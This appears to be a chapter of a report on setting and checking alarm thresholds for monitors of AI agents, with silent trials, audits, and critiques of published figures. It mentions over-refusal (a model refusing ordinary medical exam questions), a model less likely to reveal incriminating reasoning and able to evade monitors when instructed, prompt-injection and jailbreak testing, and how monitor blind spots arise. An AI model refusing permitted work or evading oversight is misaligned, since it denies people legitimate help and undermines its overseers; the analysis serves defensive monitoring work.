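A threshold that worked well on past sessions can fail on later ones, because agents, users and tools change. Before relying on an alarm, the company can run a silent trial, in which the monitor scores live traffic and records its alarms but nobody acts on them. Software engineers call this shadow mode.

### Run the alarm silently first

Medical researchers use silent trials to test a model on new patients without affecting their care. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. They chose its threshold to give 90% recall. On test images from the original data, it had a recall of 92%, a false-positive rate of 31% and an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, it flagged all 523 kidneys, and its AUROC was 0.50,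 no better than chance.

The team first suspected changes in the patients, who were younger and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, but the false-positive rate was still around 70%. After retraining, the model ranked the kidneys well in a second silent trial, with an AUROC of about 0.91, but it still flagged nearly half of those that didn't need surgery.

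Silent trials of agent monitors can also expose simple faults. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a rule against repeated boilerplate text raised a false alarm on its first day because about ten content sources legitimately used the same star-rating field. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is modest evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since at 95% confidence up to 11% of days could still have a false alarm. It is evidence about recall only if failures happened during those days.

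Comparing a new monitor with an old one isn't enough either. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a silent trial of 30,204 calls over more than 11 days, in which a new agent monitor agreed with an existing rule-based system 99.47% of the time. In all 161 disagreements, the new monitor flagged a call that the old system had allowed. The developer reviewed a sample and judged 157 of these flags correct, but already knew the monitor's verdicts. A harmful call that both systems allowed counted as agreement. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that block rates and disagreements between a silent policy and an active one aren't error rates, and that measuring error rates requires labelled cases.

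A review of medical AI, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, recommends measuring missing data, changes in the data, delays and the number of alerts during the silent period. The invented company could run its middle threshold silently for four weeks and compare the results with its forecasts.

| Measurement (invented data) | Forecast | What a different result could mean |
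|---|---|---|
| Sessions that receive a score | 400,000 | Logs are missing or cut off |
| False alarms | 400 | Harmless traffic differs from the log |
| Failures confirmed among the alarms | 28 | The base rate or recall differs from the estimate |
| Failures in an audit of 1,000 sessions just below the threshold | 1 | The monitor misses more, or fewer, than expected |
| Review time per alarm | 15 minutes | The staffing plan is wrong |

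Four weeks would be enough to measure false alarms well. If there were 400 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the weekly rate would be about 90 to 110, compared with 61 to 154 from the log. But only about 40 failures would happen in that time, and the company would learn of the 12 that scored below the threshold only through audits or complaints.

The company should keep the alarms from the people who run the agents, because their reactions would change the outcomes. Separate reviewers can label the sessions. If they discover an agent deleting live data, they should stop the agent and record the intervention. Before the trial starts, the company also has to write its own launch conditions, such as a maximum of 120 false alarms a week. Even in medicine, where silent trials are more established, a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance for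 them.

A silent trial can't show how agents and people will respond to live alarms, so the company should launch in stages. It should first send alarms to reviewers without blocking anything, then turn on blocking for a small share of traffic before expanding it.

### An audit of four activation monitors

In October 2026, Gao published an audit of monitors that read a language model's activations. Gao checked whether there was enough data to set a threshold, whether the threshold caught failures, and whether the false-positive rate carried over to new cases. The table gives the results for monitors that combined activations with features of the text. Gao aimed for 95% confidence that each false-positive rate would stay within its limit.

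| What the monitor had to predict | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | 5% limit: recall | 5% limit: actual false-positive rate | 10% limit: recall | 10% limit: actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt involves high stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey an attacker's planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
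| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The web-browsing agent's 23 harmless units were too few for either limit, as described earlier, but the other three settings had enough for both.

High AUROCs didn't ensure high recall. On high-stakes prompts, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 missed more than a third of the positive cases at the 5% false-positive limit. The small calibration set was part of the reason. With only 69 harmless prompts, Gao had to put the threshold at the highest harmless score, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%, far below the limit. More calibration data might have justified a lower threshold and caught more cases. The refusal monitor was calibrated on 372 harmless requests and still had only 72% recall. Gao had required 80% recall at both limits, and no monitor achieved it.

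The false-alarm rate exceeded its limit on new tasks when agents faced planted instructions. This was the test described earlier that allowed up to ten attempts per task, and it used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. With the threshold set for a 10% limit, a monitor using activations alone raised false alarms on 14 of 75 tasks (18.7%), and the combined monitor did so on 15 (20%). If the new tasks resembled the calibration tasks, about 4 false alarms would be expected, and 14 or more would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, but the audit didn't establish which difference between them caused the extra alarms.

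The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with a harmful attempt, below the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, and it covered one type of attack. Both agent tests used activations from a single layer of one small model. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests appeared in the original training data, though recall at the 5% limit was almost the same (71%) on the 762 that didn't. Gao had seen results on the high-stakes and refusal data before starting, and didn't choose the four settings to represent monitors in general. The audit therefore can't show how often thresholds fail in practice. It also didn't measure the burden of reviews or of wrongly blocked actions.

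### New kinds of harmless traffic

A false-positive rate can change even when the monitor and threshold stay the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a classifier that flags an AI agent's email reply if it copies too much text from stored records, since copying can spread a planted instruction to other agents. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two models, using 192 harmless replies from each, and the classifier flagged none of those replies. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, it flagged 15 (7.8%) from one and 69 (35.9%) from the other.

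The new replies answered differently worded requests and drew on records in a different format, so the test can't separate the effects of these two changes. An earlier test used the same request templates for calibration and testing, and the calibrated thresholds caused no false alarms. Half of the replies in the later test came from tasks where the user had asked for a quotation or a filled-in template, so they probably contained far more copying than ordinary email does.

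Each group of 192 replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, the calibration set is closer to 24 independent cases than to 192. No alarms in 24 cases is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 12%, so sampling error alone might explain the 7.8% rate, but not the 35.9% rate.

A threshold set on one collection of ordinary chats can also flag more prompts than intended in another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. With that many prompts, sampling error can't explain the difference. Karne filtered out conversations already marked as toxic, but some harmful prompts may have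 remained and been correctly flagged.

Calibrating on LMSYS, the harder collection, makes a monitor flag fewer prompts but miss more harmful requests. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne had 344 requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. One monitor, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 of them with its WildChat threshold and 330 with its LMSYS threshold.

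If a new group of customers raised the invented company's false-positive rate by as much, its middle threshold would produce 200 to 360 false alarms a week instead of 100. Precision would fall from 6.5% to between 2% and 3.4%. The company should therefore repeat the silent trial before it opens the agents to a new group of customers.

### Watch alarm volume and confirmed failures together

Once the alarm is live, the company should track both the number of alarms and the number that reviewers confirm. Either figure alone can mislead. If the monitor's recall halved, the middle threshold would produce about 103 alarms a week instead of 107, a change too small to notice, but confirmed failures would drop from 7 a week to 3.5 on average.

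| Weekly result (invented data) | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 107 alarms, 7 confirmed | Normal | Routine audits |
| 207 alarms, 7 confirmed | More harmless sessions, or a different kind | Alarm rates for each task and user group |
| 170 alarms, 70 confirmed | A surge in failures, or one large incident | Whether the failures share a cause |
| 101 alarms, 1 confirmed | Fewer failures, lower recall or careless reviewing | Scores of stored failures, and reviews of planted ones |
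| 20 alarms, 1 confirmed | Missing logs or a change in scores | The share of sessions scored, and the scores of stored sessions |

The company can quickly check whether the monitor itself has changed, for example because a supplier updated the model behind it, by rescoring the 40 logged failures. If the monitor now flags 14 of them instead of 28, the company knows it is catching less without waiting weeks for the confirmed count to fall. This test can't reveal a new type of failure, so the company still needs random audits of unflagged sessions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends having experts regularly read a sample of agents' logs and giving users a way to report failures.

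### Stop the alarm from choosing its own evidence

If reviewers label only alarms, the threshold determines which failures the company knows about, and those failures influence the next threshold. Suppose the invented company resets its threshold every quarter to the highest value that would have caught 90% of the failures found since the last reset. It starts at the middle threshold, which catches 70% of all failures. Every failure it finds scores above the current threshold, so the first reset lowers true recall to 63% (90% of 70%), and the second lowers it to 57%. After five resets, true recall is 41%, although the company's records show 90% recall each time.

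The bias also makes the change harder to reverse. Labels from alarms can show that raising the threshold would lose few catches, but not what lowering it would gain, because nobody has read the sessions that scored below the threshold.

Retraining the monitor on these labels could make it miss more failures. At the middle threshold, about 364 failures a year raise an alarm and 156 don't. If the company labels every unflagged session harmless, 30% of the failures in its training data have the wrong label. These are the failures the monitor already scores lowest, and retraining would lower their scores further.

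Random audits break the feedback loop, as long as they continue even when they find nothing. If the alarm blocks actions, engineers also can't see what those actions would have done. They can replay some of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system to find out.

### Recalibrate after every change

An update to the monitored model can sharply raise the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced the model underneath. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but many harmless prompts move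 above the old threshold.

A model update can also lower both the false-positive rate and recall. From one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and recall fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who watched only for extra false alarms might have taken this for an improvement.

These results came from 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of them and at least halved in one. But eight of the first nine tests replaced a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version trained to follow instructions. A company would seldom make such a large change while a monitor was in use. The other nine tests were mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled or halved in three of them. Some updates also changed the format of the prompts, and all the models were small, with at most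 9 billion parameters.

To detect such a change, a company can run its stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this method detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false warning in 11% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUROC detected only 2% of those cases.

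Setting a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, but didn't necessarily restore recall. In the worst case described above, recall was 40% before the update. After the update, it was 79% with the old threshold, which also produced the extra false alarms, and 35% with the new one.

Some updates also damage the monitor's ranking, which a new threshold can't fix. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, compared with 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after fine-tuning by default. AUROC can miss a shift in the false-positive rate, so a company should also count alarms on stored harmless prompts after updates that Duan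 found mostly safe, such as quantization.

The data needed for recalibration depend on what changed.

| Change | How to get new scores |
|---|---|
| The monitor's model, prompt or aggregation rule | Rescore the stored sessions |
| The agent's model, if a probe reads its activations while it processes prompts | Run the stored prompts through the new model |
| The agent's model, if the monitor reads transcripts | Have the new agent repeat stored tasks, and score the new transcripts |
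| The agent's tools, tasks or users | Collect new sessions in another silent trial |

When the agent changes, rescoring old transcripts isn't enough, because they show only how the old agent behaved. The new one may write longer explanations or use different commands. Running it on stored tasks in an isolated environment gives a first estimate, which the company can check on live traffic.

Each alarm record should include the versions of the monitor, its prompt and the agent, along with the threshold in force. *Persona Guardrail* logs the policy version with every decision. Without these details, the company might average precision over two different alarms and mistake the effect of an upgrade for a change in users' behaviour. The company should also keep the previous version ready to run, so that it can compare both on the same sessions and go back if the new one fails.

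### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An adaptive threshold changes automatically as traffic changes. The simplest kind always flags the same share of sessions, which keeps the workload steady. It also corrects for harmless shifts, such as an update that raises all scores. The danger is that it adjusts in the same way to a real rise in failures.

Suppose the invented company uses an adaptive threshold that always flags its 107 highest-scoring sessions a week. If failures rose from 10 to 100 a week, the fixed middle threshold would raise about 170 alarms and catch 70 failures. The adaptive threshold would still raise 107 alarms and catch about 54 failures, assuming that catches and false alarms change evenly between the middle and high thresholds. If failures rose to 1,000, the adaptive threshold could catch at most 107 of them, or 11%, while the fixed threshold would catch 700. Because the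 adaptive threshold's alarm volume would stay the same throughout, the company could notice the problem only from the share of alarms confirmed, and only if reviewers reported it promptly.

Shire and Kim measured this effect by testing a method that, after an update, puts the new threshold at the same rank in live traffic as the old one had. The method worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, recall fell to 21% to 32%, compared with 35% to 72% for thresholds set from stored harmless prompts. At a harmful share of 25%, the method's recall was 4% to 7%.

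A safer design adjusts the threshold using confirmed harmless sessions, which a surge in failures can't affect if the labels are right. The company can refresh this set regularly with newly audited sessions to keep up with changes in ordinary work. It can also require a person to approve any large adjustment, and keep counting how many sessions cross the old threshold. If that count rises sharply but the adaptive alarm doesn't go off, someone should read the extra sessions before accepting the new threshold.

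### Measure the reviewers as well

An alarm prevents harm only if reviewers recognise the failures it flags, and frequent false alarms may make them less careful. The low threshold flags 9 failures a week, compared with 7 at the middle one, but it also raises more false alarms. If reviewers recognise every failure at the middle threshold, they have to recognise at least 78% at the low one to catch as many.

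Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's actions, described earlier, supports this concern. Testers who had already seen many requests refused dangerous commands less than half as often as testers did overall. But the people who saw many requests may have differed from the others. The test also measured approvals of mostly routine actions, not investigations of alarms, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a trained reviewer can handle.

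Industry surveys offer weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor. Just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and fix an anomaly, and false positives were among the obstacles they cited most often. The invented company can't substitute this figure for its own review times, because the survey covered anomalies of all kinds and the time from detection to repair may include waiting as well as work.

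The company can test its reviewers by planting known failures among the alarms and recording how many they recognise, how long each review takes and how many alarms the reviewer had already read that day. If it planted 10 a week for ten weeks and reviewers recognised 80 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the recognition rate would be about 71% to 87%. But at the middle threshold, planting 10 a week would raise the share of alarms that are failures from one in 15 to about one in seven. That might make reviewers more alert, and the test would then overstate how well they do in an ordinary week.

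## Judge published precision and recall figures

Operators often have to judge a monitor by someone else's published figures. One alarm can produce very different figures that are all correct, as the invented company's middle threshold shows.

| Question to ask | One true figure (invented data) | Another true figure |
|---|---|---|
| What does one alarm cover? | False alarms on 0.1% of sessions | False alarms for about 2% of users a week, if sessions are independent |
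| Which failures did the test include? | Recall of 88% on deleted files | Recall of 0% on data sent outside |
| How common were failures in the test? | Precision of 58% on the log | Precision of 6.5% in deployment |
| Who labelled the cases that raised no alarm? | Recall of 100%, if reviewers read only alarms | Recall of 70%, with all 40 failures |
| Did the developers fix the threshold before they saw the test cases? | Recall of 75% on the four older incidents | Recall of 25% on the two newer ones |
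| How many separate incidents were there? | Recall between 53% and 83%, from 40 "independent" sessions | Between 22% and 96% of incidents detected, from six incidents |

A reader should also check how a study counted the cases that the monitor refused to judge. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, tested whether language models could identify the hazardous records in a set of 844. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign records, and its recall on the toxins it did assess was 2.4%. If refusals count as alarms, its recall was about 83% and its false-positive rate about 38%. These last two figures are the relevant ones for an operator whose system blocks every record that the model refuses to assess.

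### Precision without recall: Snowflake's agent monitor

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has published results for a monitor meant to detect people who use AI agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. The company ran it on internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
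| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4% if only the confirmed cases count, and at most 8% if every unresolved case was a real detection. For each confirmed case, reviewers read about 27 sessions of authorised work. That might still be worthwhile, since the invented company's low threshold can be worth using at a precision of only 0.45%.

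These results can't show the monitor's recall, because it had flagged all 610 sessions. Snowflake also doesn't say how many sessions the monitor checked in total, so readers can't calculate its false-positive rate or estimate the base rate.

Another company could get a very different precision. Most of Snowflake's false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. A company with few security engineers might have fewer of these false alarms, but it might also have fewer real failures. Precision also depends on what counts as a failure. Snowflake's 21 confirmed cases include attempts that other controls blocked, and agents that went beyond what the user had asked for. A customer who counted only completed, harmful actions would get a lower number. Snowflake doesn't say how many separate people or incidents were behind the 21 cases.

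Snowflake is reporting on its own product, tested on its own data, with no outside check. Its account is still more candid than most marketing, because it says the results don't measure accuracy in production and includes a figure that makes the monitor look rather poor. Snowflake also froze the data, prompts and settings for each run. It is now using the results to improve the product, so a better score on the same sessions would be weak evidence of improvement.

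The page also mentions "98.2% accuracy" in a list of plans for the next phase, without describing a test. This figure can't be the share of the 610 flags that were correct. Even if it came from a sound test, it would mean 1,800 wrong decisions a week on the invented company's traffic, while an alarm that never sounded would make 10.

### Three systems in one paper: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block conversations that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), reports on three versions. Taking the best figure from each would give a combination that no single version achieved.

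| | Prototype | Improved version for the same subjects | Improved version for chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | A sample of the queries from those attacks | 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of training |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Fewer successful attacks than the prototype | Over 95% refused |
| Effect on real traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

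Attackers spent 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets a model to answer nearly every harmful question in a field. That result is impressive, but the prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, and the attackers never targeted the improved versions.

The 95% figure comes from a test that covered many attack methods but few subjects, because every attack was an attempt to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The figure also includes refusals by the model itself, which turned down 14% of the attacks without any classifier. The classifiers stopped about 94% of the rest.

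Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, they let false positives rise by at most 0.5 points. If they also measured the final recall on the same attacks, the figure would be too high, though probably only slightly with thousands of attacks.

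The increase of 0.38 percentage points was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With a count that small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry-related questions, so a chemistry department should expect a larger increase in wrong refusals than this average.

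A newer model seems to have a similar problem. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused ordinary medical questions, including exam questions on anatomy and physiology, at rates well above Anthropic's reported average of under 5% of sessions. The first rate is a share of questions rather than sessions, and an outside test couldn't establish whether Anthropic's classifier caused the refusals.

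### Fewer refusals in the 2026 successor

In a silent trial on real traffic in December 2025, the new version of the classifiers would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the original paper, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%. They also tested a rebuilt version of the older design, and the difference between it and the new version is much smaller.

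| System | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as its first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

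The final system refused about a third less traffic than the rebuilt older design, but more than either of the two intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older design needed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that uses more computing.

A serious weakness here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rate of serious weaknesses is the number of these attacks divided by the number of queries the testers sent, including failed attempts. It isn't the same as recall, and it also depends on the testers' skill and persistence. Some expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, although nobody in the programme had.

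Testers found one weakness in the final system, which is encouraging, but one is also too few for a reliable comparison with the rebuilt older design. If the two were equally weak, testers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

Refusal rates don't show how many refusals were correct either. They do allow a quick check, because an alarm can't catch more failures than there are:

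precision ≤ base rate / share of cases flagged.

If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the final system's refusals could be correct. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the maximum would be 2.6%. These figures are only examples because the real base rate is unknown, but dividing an assumed base rate by the flag rate gives the maximum precision for any alarm whose flag rate is public.

### Epic's sepsis alarm in hospitals

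Hospitals had a similar problem with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

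Epic's sepsis alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases (its recall) and had a precision of 12%, according to Patient Safety Solutions. It sounded for 18% of all patients, with about seven false alarms for every correct one. An alarm that picked 18% of patients at random would have had a recall of 18% and a precision of 7%, so Epic's did less than twice as well as chance on both measures.

Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies with 922,754 cases in total and found a similarly low average AUROC of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals far more than chance would explain.

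Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. They disagreed partly about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

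The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a correct alarm can add nothing to what they know. An agent monitor could look equally good if it learned to recognise error messages from controls that had already blocked the agent.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found that it beat the first version at all four. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

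To compare the sites, the researchers looked up the threshold that gave 60% recall at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Recall if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

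The researchers chose each threshold to produce 60% recall, so the study's result is how much the threshold had to vary, not the recall itself. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

MetroHealth's alarm had a third of the false-positive rate of Oregon's, but Oregon's had higher precision because sepsis was more than three times as common there. At Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's alarm would have had a precision of about 50%. Comparing the alarms by precision alone would have favored the worse one.

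The last row of the table corrects for patients left out of the analysis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before the alarm had a usable score. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases. The exclusion makes sense for judging the scores, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning should count the excluded patients as missed.

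### One warning per patient or one every few hours

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters when everything else stays the same. The researchers ran the second version silently in three Massachusetts hospitals, with a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They then analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways.

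| | One result per hospital stay | Repeated predictions during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

The first method used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed sepsis, from the whole stay. It therefore left out any false alarms that a sepsis patient had set off days earlier. Every hour, the second method took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight.

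The result for repeated predictions better reflects what a doctor experiences if every high score triggers a message. The result per stay is more relevant if the first alarm puts the patient on a watch list and later ones change nothing. Tuttle and colleagues also tried silencing the alarm for eight hours after each warning, a common way to reduce interruptions. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A company that silences repeated alarms about the same agent session should therefore measure recall with the silencing turned on.

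### Monitor figures in system cards

Some system cards, which AI developers publish to describe a model's safety tests, include results from monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) comes closest to giving recall and false-positive rates. It charts the shares of positive and negative cases that a monitor judged correctly when it read the model's reasoning, across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. The tests are artificial, so the results don't show how the monitor performs on real traffic.

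OpenAI also found problems with the labels. In one evaluation, the monitor flagged reasoning in which the model appeared to use a hint, but the label depended on whether the hint had changed the final answer. A flag could therefore be right about the reasoning and still count as a false positive. OpenAI warns that one of its recall figures comes from few positive cases, and it plans to leave two of the evaluations out of future cards until it has fixed them.

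More often, developers publish the number of flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may misbehave half as often, or the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor's recall was 80% for Sol but 40% for Astra, the flags would fall from 80 to 40.

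This is a real possibility because OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. But most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to try, and other evaluations also found it better behaved than Sol. Some of the drop in flags therefore probably reflects better behavior, but the flags alone can't show how much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the card, gives neither recall nor precision for the monitor.

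Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that its monitoring found certain unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and no cases of malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. The true rate of unwanted behaviours could be up to 0.02% if the monitor caught half of them, or up to 0.2% if it caught one in twenty.

A claim of perfect recall needs the same scrutiny. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents caught every interaction that employees had independently reported. Employees had already noticed these failures, so they may be easier to detect than the rest. The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported five unrelated failures and the monitor had caught them all, its recall on failures of that kind could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

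### Official requirements

Neither Snowflake nor OpenAI's safety overview cites an official minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate for monitors of AI agents. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra, and the company now monitors all of the model's external traffic that involves tools, but the overview sets no error rate for the monitor to meet. The researchers in the sepsis study chose the 60% recall themselves rather than taking it from a medical standard.

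A regulator may still have set such a limit, so an operator should check the rules for its own industry and country. A required rate would also need a unit, a definition of failure and a rule for refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 could pass or fail an 80% recall requirement on the same 844 biosecurity records, depending on how refusals are counted.
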